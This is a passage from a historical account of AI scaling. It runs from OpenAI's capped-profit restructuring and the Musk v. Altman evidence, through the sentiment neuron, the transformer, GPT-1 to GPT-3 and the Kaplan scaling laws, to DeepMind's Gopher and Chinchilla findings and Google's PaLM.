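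The new structure let investors and employees hold stakes but capped each investor's return. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

That cap was so high that, unless the company became enormously successful, a first-round investor would usually do about as well as an ordinary shareholder. It was twice the figure Zilis had reported a year earlier. OpenAI justified it by citing the risks its first investors were taking, and said it expected lower caps in later rounds. If AGI created as much wealth as OpenAI hoped, the nonprofit could still receive most of the returns.

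The other safeguards concerned control. The nonprofit's board ran the company. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in it, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their money. These safeguards addressed the conflict between investors' interests and the promise to assist a rival, but only if the board was willing to act against the people who funded the lab.

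The draft that Altman sent Musk on 6 March was franker in places than the published post. In the draft, OpenAI said it hadn't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit, which the post omitted. Both versions put off deciding how to make money until OpenAI had created safe AGI, but OpenAI added in the draft that it was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim". Altman told Musk in the same email that he was already discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment.

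In July 2019 Microsoft, which had its own cloud business, invested $1 billion in OpenAI, about seven times all the cash the nonprofit had raised. According to Fortune, OpenAI was at a disadvantage because corporate labs often belonged to companies with cloud businesses and so didn't have to pay market rates for computing. OpenAI Five had trained on Google's cloud, but by December 2018 Altman was arranging to move the lab's computing to Microsoft.

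The investment was a tenth of what Sutskever thought AGI hardware might ultimately cost. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) called it "merely petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need.

### Evidence from a lawsuit

Both sides in *Musk v. Altman* quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. According to call notes OpenAI later published, he had asked how to turn the nonprofit into something that was both essentially philanthropic and a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning some kind of for-profit company.

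The fuller record also reflects poorly on OpenAI. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that if the founders claimed to be committed to the nonprofit and turned it into a company three months later, "it was a lie". He also wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replies that the founders never told Musk they had accepted his terms for a commitment.

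But OpenAI's December 2024 timeline leaves out two messages that the court case made public, both in the *OpenAI Email Archives*. On 22 September 2017, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee it. Later that day she reported that Altman was happy to keep it too. Musk could reasonably have taken these messages as reassurance, though they weren't a binding promise.

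The 2026 verdict can't show whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission, because the jury ruled only on whether Musk had sued in time.

The evidence on compute is better. Sutskever wrote his 2017 emails years before the lawsuit, and Musk's replies show that he accepted the need for more hardware. OpenAI's later account of how much money the founders thought they needed is doubtful. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that they had all come to understand in early 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year". The figures they wrote down in 2017 were smaller: less than $10 billion of hardware in total, and at most $150 million for 2018. OpenAI gave the larger figure while defending its change of legal form, and it seems to have attributed some of its later ambitions to 2017.

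## Language models and scaling laws, 2017 to 2020

In April 2017, Sutskever and two colleagues published the results of a fairly small experiment in which they trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. The network also learned to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Two months later, Sutskever told Musk that progress came from running big experiments quickly. OpenAI was still focused mainly on games at the time, but three years later its largest training run was a language model.

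### The sentiment neuron

A network can learn to predict text without labels, but the usual way of teaching it about sentiment requires people to first mark thousands of reviews as positive or negative. Sutskever had included learning from unlabelled data in the list of unsolved problems he sent Musk in 2016.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a *recurrent network* on 82 million reviews, about 38 billion characters. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries forward a running summary of what came before. Here the summary was 4,096 numbers, which the network updated after each character and used to predict the next. The network had roughly 80 million parameters, and one pass through the text took about a month on four graphics processors. Counting each character as a token, the 6 × parameters × tokens estimate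 gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 40 times AlexNet's total.

The researchers then tested whether the summaries were useful for anything besides prediction. They ran labelled film reviews through the network, took the 4,096-number summary at the end of each, and fitted a simple formula that weighed those numbers to classify the review. This method classified 91.8% of one standard set of sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to beat every earlier result.

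Nearly all the information about sentiment was in one of the 4,096 numbers, the "sentiment neuron". On a set of longer film reviews, a simple cut-off on that number classified 92.3% correctly, and using all 4,096 raised this only to 92.9%. When the researchers fixed this number at a positive value, the network generated lines like "Best hammock ever!" At a negative value, it generated complaints about blank packages and broken parts. Nobody had programmed the network to track sentiment, but doing so makes the next character easier to predict because happy and unhappy customers use different words.

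The network was less accurate on text other than product reviews. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, training on ten thousand times as many labelled examples improved its accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and a simple method that counted short phrases ended up slightly more accurate. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling". They blamed it partly on the training text, since product reviews rarely discuss hospitality or location, and a more general model would need text on a wider range of subjects.

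### Why the transformer suits parallel hardware

Recurrent networks also use graphics processors inefficiently. These processors work best when they can do thousands of calculations at once, but a recurrent network can't process the hundredth token until it has summarised the first 99. And that summary has to contain anything the network will need later.

In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*. It represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. In every layer, a step called *attention* compares each token's list with those of the earlier tokens and adds in a mix of them, weighted by relevance. In "the keys that I left on the kitchen table are", the model can draw directly on "keys" when it processes "are", however many words come between them, without relying on a running summary of the text. A second step then transforms each token's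 list separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

During training the program already has the whole text, so it can process every position at the same time, hiding the later tokens from each one. A passage of 1,024 tokens gives 1,024 predictions in a single pass. The layers still have to run in order, but there are only dozens of them. (A finished model loses this advantage when it writes, because it has to produce one token before it can start on the next.)

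*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) calculates that a transformer of standard proportions has about 12 × layers × width² parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600, which gives 1.5 billion parameters. Attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens, adds only about 5% to GPT-2's compute per token over a context of 1,024 tokens, so the estimate of training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens can leave it out.

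Gwern thinks that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, given enough compute, and that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. Even so, the transformer was the kind of new idea that OpenAI's founders had hoped for in 2016, and one of its main effects was to make it worthwhile to buy more hardware.

### GPT-1 and GPT-2

OpenAI presented GPT-1, a transformer with 117 million parameters, in June 2018. Radford and his colleagues trained it to predict text from books, then *fine-tuned* it for specific tasks by training it further on a small labelled dataset for each one.

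Before GPT-1, Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who later co-founded and led Anthropic, thought that predicting text would force a model to learn a lot. A model needs some arithmetic to continue "two plus two equals", and it needs to track what each character has seen to continue a story. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023) that GPT-1 convinced him because a little extra training could adapt one language model to many tasks, which he called "halfway to everywhere".

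GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had about 13 times as many parameters as the first GPT and was trained on a much broader range of text. OpenAI collected web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, as a simple way to find pages that somebody thought worth reading. OpenAI at first released only a smaller version because it feared misuse, so the lab was already becoming less open, as Sutskever had expected in 2016.

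In a second interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei attributed much of GPT-2's improvement to its training text. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting fiction hadn't helped much with other tasks. GPT-2 could, for example, continue a list of house sizes and prices, in effect fitting a line through the numbers, though not very well. OpenAI had changed the model's size and its data together, so the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 is poor evidence of what size alone does.

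### The "Big Blob of Compute" memo

Amodei had been making a broader case for scale inside OpenAI, in a memo titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". His views came from working on speech recognition at Baidu, where he had tried the simplest changes he could think of, such as adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and found that they kept helping. Then he met Sutskever, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that the pattern extended beyond speech.

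For years, public evidence of the memo's contents came mainly from Amodei's memory. He has twice told Patel that it listed seven factors that matter, while most clever techniques don't, but his two lists differ, and in 2023 he had forgotten the seventh factor. In 2026 the journalist Kevin Roose announced in *The Essay That Started the AI Race* that he had obtained a copy and was publishing the first 10 of its more than 25 pages. One passage compares building intelligence to growing a snowflake, which nobody can assemble from bits of ice but forms by itself under the right conditions. In brackets, Amodei matched each condition to part of a training run.

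| Factor | Amodei in 2023 | Amodei in 2026 | Snowflake passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameters | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantity of data | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "quantity of experience" |
| Quality and breadth of data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Length of training | No | Yes | Yes, as waiting "long enough" |
| What training rewards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A design that fits the structure of the data | Yes | No | Perhaps, as "shape" |
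| Stable numbers during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The passage broadly supports his recollections. It also shows that "compute" in the title was shorthand, because hardware was only one of the conditions. The date is less certain. Amodei and Roose both say 2017, and Amodei said in 2023 that he wrote it around the time of the transformer paper. But in 2026 he said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, which would make it 2018.

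Roose probably gives the memo too much credit when he suggests that it may have started the AI race. Several early OpenAI employees told him it had changed their thinking, but Amodei says he showed it to only a few people and that it wasn't particularly about language models. Sutskever and Brockman also wanted huge clusters by mid-2017 or soon after, for agents that play games.

Amodei recalls that when he saw scaling in language models in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would lead to the kind of AI he now expects. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he said while speaking there that his group recognized scaling laws in 2019 and 2020, when it had measurements to rely on.

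### The scaling laws of January 2020

In 2017, researchers at Baidu found power laws linking error to the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, later measured how a transformer's loss depends on parameters, data and compute together.

The researchers trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the parameters that only convert tokens and positions into numbers, because the trend was cleaner without them. The training text was an enlarged version of GPT-2's training set, with 20 million documents and 23 billion tokens, though some models were trained on as few as 22 million tokens. Most runs made 250,000 updates, each using 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, so a run on the full set went through it nearly six times. The researchers measured the loss on text they had kept out of training.

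They found three power laws:

**L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076**

**L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095**

**L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050**

- L is the loss. Raising e, about 2.718, to the power of the loss gives the *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as unsure.
- N is the number of parameters. The first law assumes plenty of data and training until the model has almost stopped improving.
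- D is the number of tokens in the training set. The second law assumes a large model and stops training before the model starts to memorise its text.
- C is compute in petaflop/s-days. The third law assumes that the lab divides its compute between model size and training in the best way.

The exponents determine how much each kind of growth helps.

| What grows | Loss falls with twice as much | Loss falls with ten times as much | Growth needed to halve the loss |
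|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | 9,000 times |
| Data | 6% | 20% | 1,500 times |
| Compute | 3% | 11% | 1 million times |

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the first law predicts a loss of 2.38, which is like choosing between 11 equally likely tokens. A tenfold increase to 10 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by only 16%, to 1.99, or about 7 tokens.

It also depends on having enough text. Kaplan and colleagues combined the first two laws into one formula:

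**L(N, D) = [(8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^(0.076 ÷ 0.095) + 5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D]^0.095**

Trained on 23 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 2.43. Making it ten times larger without adding text lowers the loss to 2.19, a cut of 10% instead of the 16% expected with enough data. The researchers' rule of thumb was that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid this penalty.

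The most consequential finding concerned how to use extra compute. If a lab gets ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.4 times larger and training it on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Most of those extra tokens should go into larger updates, so that the number of updates rises by only about 7%. Bigger models learn more from each token, so it is better to stop training one early than to train a small one until it stops improving. This suited a lab with many processors, which could share out the work of each larger update. (In 2022 DeepMind found that this recipe used too little data for models of that size.)

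A model's shape mattered much less than researchers had assumed. With the parameter count fixed, a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with GPT-2's shape. Loss on books and Wikipedia was higher than on the web text used for training, but the two improved roughly in parallel, which was evidence that the models weren't just learning the quirks of one dataset.

The scaling laws can't hold forever, because they predict that loss would eventually approach zero, and people's next words aren't fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves must flatten before loss reaches zero. Later researchers usually add a constant for the loss that no model can remove, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) explains.

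Nobody has a satisfying explanation of why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still calls it an open question. Amodei guesses that language has a few common patterns and a long tail of rare ones, so each tenfold increase in scale captures more of the tail. But rare patterns in language can't be the whole explanation, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law curves even when small transformers learned from random walks on a random network of points, where neither the network nor the walks had any power law in them.

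### Why small gains could justify large bets

Using ten times the compute to cut loss by only 11% could still be worthwhile, mainly because the gain was predictable. Like Baidu's curves, the new scaling laws let a lab estimate a large model's loss from small ones. Nobody can make such an estimate for a new idea, which may take years and then fail. A manager choosing between hiring researchers and buying processors could estimate the gain only for the processors.

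Loss is also an average over all tokens, so a small change in it can hide a large change in something people care about. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the model's probability of giving the right answer rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the loss on those tokens falls from 6.9 to 0.7, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0006.

Abilities are harder to forecast than loss. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that nobody could say in advance when a model would learn to add or to write code. A model's probability of giving the right answer may climb from one in a million to one in a thousand while every answer people check is still wrong, so gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump. A lab that relied on the scaling laws could therefore predict that loss would fall, but could only hope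 that useful abilities would follow.

Loss also doesn't measure whether a model's statements are true, since a good predictor of human writing has to predict the mistakes in it. Nor does it measure whether the model will follow instructions or determine what the model should value. Amodei says the training job is "facts not values" and doesn't expect good values to appear from scale alone. He also says scaling could fail even if loss keeps falling, because the few tokens that matter most for difficult work, such as advanced programming, could have too little influence on the average loss.

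OpenAI was still using perplexity in November 2026, when it published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and proposed using the measure to help pace AI development, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #196*.

### GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, was an expensive test of the prediction. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. That is some 270 times what Kaplan and colleagues would have needed to train their largest model at their usual settings. Gwern estimated the cost at around $5 million.

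GPT-3 mostly used GPT-2's design at a larger scale, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288. It still learned only by predicting the next token, mainly in text from the web. Gwern called it an obsolete design from early 2018 and thought this was alarming because a lab could easily build something better.

Kaplan and colleagues' compute law predicts a loss of about 1.76 for a training run of this size. The formula OpenAI fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller relatives gives 1.73. The models were trained on different text, so the close match is partly luck, but the trend clearly still held. Gwern had half expected it to break, because several large models from other labs had made him suspect that returns would diminish by about 100 billion parameters.

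No one had made such a forecast for some of the new abilities. GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input, which OpenAI called *few-shot learning*. A user might type three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most likely continuation is the French for the fourth word, so a good enough predictor translates it. GPT-3 could pick up arithmetic, anagrams and the analogy questions from American college entrance exams in the same way. Its parameters didn't change when it did this, whereas GPT-1 had needed fine-tuning for each new task.

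GPT-3 also had weaknesses that sceptics could point to. In OpenAI's own tests, it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but usually got five-digit sums wrong. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and on many standard tests it scored below smaller models fine-tuned for the task. Its longer texts could repeat or contradict themselves, or wander off the subject. Gwern blamed some of the arithmetic errors on tokenisation, which splits numbers into uneven pieces, and some other failures on badly written prompts. He also thought standard tests missed much of what was impressive about the model, such as its jokes and its mostly working code.

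Gwern writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, which overstates the drop. He seems to have calculated GPT-2's loss of 3.3 in bits, but GPT-3's loss of 1.73 is in nats, a larger unit. GPT-2's perplexity of about 10 corresponds to 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by closer to a quarter, and the two models' losses were measured on different text. The correction arguably strengthens his argument, because the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss.

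### The scaling hypothesis and its critics in 2020

Gwern's essay drew a theory of intelligence from these results. His "strong scaling hypothesis" is that a network built on a design such as the transformer develops sophisticated behaviour as it grows, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all its tasks at once. He thinks human brains are largely scaled-up primate brains, with no special organ for intelligence, and that capable networks are, in much the same way, scaled-up versions of weak ones.

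To explain how this could happen, he also treats a large network as a collection of many smaller ones, each predicting the text in a different way. Early in training, those that memorise or use superficial clues do best because they are quick to learn, and with little data they can be enough. But there are 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, and memorising them all takes far more space than learning a method for adding. With enough examples, the method also predicts better, so training comes to favour it. He thinks few-shot learning arose similarly, because the text contained so many small tasks that learning how to pick up a new one became more efficient than learning each one separately.

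This is plausible, but he had no direct evidence that it happened inside GPT-3. GPT-3's results on five-digit sums suggest that it hadn't learned a general method of addition, though a larger model might.

Critics at the time had several serious objections, and later models have answered some of them better than others.

Many thought that GPT-3 only matched patterns, recombining phrases from its training text, and couldn't reason. Later results count against this as a claim about what language models could ever do. In 2023, when models were only beginning to prove simple theorems, Amodei conceded that a few years earlier one could have argued that they would never reason or program. In November 2026 Zvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They couldn't have copied that proof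 from the web. But by then labs were also training their models heavily with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough by itself, which is closer to what Gwern argued in 2020.

Some linguists argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. Later models can use words correctly in long, unfamiliar tasks, which answers the practical version of the objection. The philosophical version is about what counts as understanding, which test scores won't settle. Many later models also learn from images, so they can't be used to test the claim about text alone.

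Gwern reports that many researchers thought it absurd to spend 100 times as much as GPT-3 had cost. He replied that budgets machine learning researchers considered large were tiny by the standards of governments and big science, and that models with trillions of parameters might cost only $10 million to $100 million. He was right that someone would pay that much, though this doesn't show that the spending was worthwhile.

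One worry was that the world might not hold enough text. Another objection was that people learn language from far less of it than models do. Amodei estimated in 2023 that a person encounters perhaps hundreds of millions of words by the age of 18, whereas models trained on hundreds of billions to trillions. In 2026 he still called this a genuine puzzle. He suggested that pretraining may partly play the role that evolution played for people, since a model starts from random numbers and a baby doesn't, but he guessed that the puzzle wouldn't matter in practice. Better results from more data don't answer the critics, who were objecting to how much data models need.

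Gwern was least accurate about other labs. In 2020 he thought that OpenAI was making a start-up's bet on a truth its larger rivals didn't believe, and that GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race. Elsewhere in the essay he asked whether it might, with labs soon discussing models 100 times the size, and in October 2025 he added the answer "Roughly, yes."

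## How DeepMind, Google and Anthropic came to scaling, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI got to GPT-3 first, although DeepMind had looked better placed to build it. DeepMind had far more researchers, funding from Google, and access to Google's own chips for training. In 2017 it had already used about half as much compute on AlphaGo Zero as OpenAI later used on GPT-3. But DeepMind published nothing comparable to GPT-3 until December 2021. A few months later, it found that the leading labs, including OpenAI, had been making their models too big and training them on too little text.

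### Why DeepMind didn't build GPT-3

In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind employee argues that GPT-3 didn't look like an achievement before it was built. Go and protein folding were problems a lab could solve, but nobody knew how long a language model would have to train before it counted as a success. Question-answering tests didn't capture what it was like to use one. A lab that judges itself by papers in elite journals such as *Nature* is unlikely to spend heavily on a project with no clear path to publication in them.

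The employee also points to the low status of engineering. Academic reviewers often reject engineering papers for lack of novelty, and relatively few of GPT-3's authors had the usual elite background in machine learning research. OpenAI cared more about building systems that seemed intelligent to the people using them. In his history of DeepMind, Mallaby similarly writes that Sutskever loved OpenAI's respect for engineers, while Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed its work as brute force.

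Gwern put more weight on money in 2020. He thought that because DeepMind had Google's support, it had no reason to stake everything on one idea and could work through the brain's abilities one at a time. OpenAI, in his view, could never have beaten DeepMind that way, so it had little to lose by betting on scale. The former employee's account weakens this contrast a little, since by 2019 OpenAI also had a big technology company behind it. But the former employee agreed that OpenAI had something to prove, because people commonly thought it lacked focus.

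The dates help to separate these explanations. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) presented Gopher, DeepMind's answer to GPT-3, in December 2021. The paper dates the model to December 2020 and says DeepMind collected its web text that November, six months after GPT-3 appeared. DeepMind's funding and culture can't have changed much in those six months, but GPT-3 had given it evidence that the approach worked and a set of scores to beat. The lack of a clear target therefore seems to explain the delay best, though culture and comfortable funding may explain why DeepMind waited for someone else to provide one.

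### Reward, agents and AlphaFold

DeepMind's researchers also had their own theory of how to reach AGI, which centered on agents that act in the world. Such an agent can connect words to things it sees and does, which researchers call *grounding*, while a language model trained on text has only people's descriptions of those things.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, made the broadest version of this case with three colleagues, including Sutton, in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They argued that an agent pursuing reward in a rich enough environment would have to develop perception, language and social skills. A squirrel that only wants food still has to recognise nuts and remember where it buried them. Gwern makes a similar argument about language models. He also expects a simple goal to produce complex abilities when simpler ones aren't enough to achieve it. Silver and his colleagues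 didn't show that any existing method could learn so much in a reasonable time, and DeepMind's best results with reinforcement learning had come from games that a computer can simulate easily.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's greatest success of the period, fits neither theory very well. In November 2020 the program won a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered anything around 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

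AlphaFold learned from known protein structures rather than from rewards, and its designers built much of what was known about proteins into the network. Training took a few weeks on hardware that was modest compared with GPT-3's. AlphaFold's success is good evidence for the way DeepMind had always worked, which was to choose a well-defined scientific problem and put excellent researchers on it. DeepMind fell behind in language models, but it would be odd to say it had fallen behind in AI generally.

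### What Gopher gained from scale

Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, and DeepMind trained it on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens. It mostly used GPT-2's design. Rae and colleagues tested it on 152 tasks. They had earlier language models' results for 124 of those tasks, and Gopher did better on 100 of the 124.

They also trained five smaller models, the largest with 7.1 billion parameters, on the same text for the same number of tokens to see what size and compute contributed. Gopher beat the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on about half the tasks and did no better than them on 16. One of the most striking gains was on multiple-choice questions from high-school reading exams, where the 7.1-billion-parameter model got 31% right, not much better than guessing, and Gopher got 72%.

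Gopher improved least in mathematics, logic and common sense. It did worse than smaller models on high-school mathematics and abstract algebra. The researchers wrote that for some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning, "it is unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs". In fact-checking, Gopher had more factual knowledge than the small models but was no better at telling false claims from claims that the evidence given could not settle. In one conversation, it put e^(iπ) + 1 at 2 (it is 0), wrongly denied that South America has any French-speaking territory, and said it had no doubts about its answers.

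Rae and colleagues suggested that predicting text may teach a model facts more easily than mathematics, or that a still larger model might suddenly learn to reason. They also expected more efficient designs to replace the standard transformer. DeepMind had already built a model with 7 billion parameters that could look up passages in its training text, and it predicted text about as well as GPT-3 with less than a tenth of the training compute. So DeepMind had begun large training runs without accepting the scaling hypothesis.

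### Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute

DeepMind had collected about 2.35 trillion tokens of text but trained Gopher on only 13% of that amount, or roughly 300 billion tokens. Nearly all the largest models of the time were trained on about that many, and Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to use most of any extra compute for bigger models.

In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested that advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways:

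1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and at 1,500 levels of compute noted which run had the lowest loss.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. A small model can learn only so much, and a very large one uses up the budget before it has read enough, so the lowest loss lies somewhere between.
3. They fitted a formula to the final losses from all these runs.

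The three methods gave similar answers. The best number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, depending on the method, compared with 0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' work. A power of 0.5 means that parameters and tokens should grow in the same proportion.

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Chinchilla: parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
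| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

If the two grow equally, the ratio between them stays the same, and Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates put it at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.7 and Gopher 1.1. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the rule becomes

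**compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²**

where N is the number of parameters. Gopher's compute was about 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives 69 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's actual size. GPT-3's compute would have suited a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

The fitted formula shows why. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a version from Epoch AI, a research group that re-analysed the data to correct small errors in the original fit:

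**loss = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.3658**

D is the number of training tokens. The constant is the loss that no model can remove. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. The table applies the formula to three ways of spending 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and to DeepMind's two large models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Total loss |
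|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 0.45 | 0.28 | 2.55 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 0.28 | 0.46 | 2.56 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher's shortage of training text raised its loss more than twice as much as its limited size did, so adding parameters was a poor use of compute. Because the exponents relating loss to model size and to the amount of text are nearly the same, the best plan at any compute budget is to increase both at about the same rate.

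DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 43.9 | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| High-school reading exams | 46.8 | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Last word of a passage | 76.2 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
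| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.8 |

Chinchilla's score on the exam questions was already above 63.4%, the average forecast for June 2023 from professional-standard forecasters competing for prizes. It also took much less computation to run than Gopher, because it had a quarter as many parameters. But it did worse than Gopher in formal logic and college mathematics, two of the areas where Gopher's size had helped least.

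The comparison has some limitations. DeepMind had also changed the optimiser and the way it split text into tokens. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests where this mattered most. They had only two large models to compare. But the gains were broad, and the team had predicted them from its small experiments.

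The case for compute remained as strong after Chinchilla, but text became much more important. On Epoch AI's fit, Gopher would have needed about 80% more training compute to match Chinchilla, and any lab could apply Chinchilla's better training recipe to a bigger cluster. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens of text and over 200 times Gopher's compute. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that "the race to train larger and larger models" was producing models that performed well below what was possible with the same compute.

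According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for a lab that wants the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text. Reaching the same loss then costs more in training, but the company saves money on every answer.

### Why the two studies disagreed

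Hoffmann and colleagues thought the main cause was the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each change to the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. When they measured a model's loss after far fewer tokens, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been if they had planned a shorter run.

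Later experiments suggest that this was a minor factor. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result with models of up to 900 million parameters, then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Method | Power of compute | Growth in model size for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
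| Count the compute in the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

(The first figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their raw result, 0.88, to allow for the size of their updates.)

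The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute. The omission matters little for a large model, but the layer can account for most of a tiny model's compute. Their *warm-up*, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model. Small models needed extra text just to get through it, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly as models got bigger. With both problems fixed and the other settings tuned, the result matched Chinchilla's even though the learning rate never fell.

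Pearce and Song also attribute the difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. These make up half the total in a network with about 10 million other parameters, but only a tiny share in a very large model. As a small model grows, Kaplan's count therefore increases faster than the model's true size. When Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Chinchilla's formula, using Kaplan's counting method and range of sizes, they got powers of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny networks and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they used Kaplan's count.

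The two explanations overlap but differ slightly on which mistake mattered most. Both support Chinchilla's rule. According to both, the error came from experiments on models so small that details of bookkeeping and warm-up changed the trend. Labs then extended that trend to models hundreds of times larger, and for about two years they made those models too big.

### Google adopts the strategy with PaLM

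In April 2022, a week after the Chinchilla paper, Google presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Google researchers had already built networks with more than a trillion parameters, but those networks used only some of them for each token, while PaLM used all of its parameters. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens with 6,144 of its newest chips, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's total.

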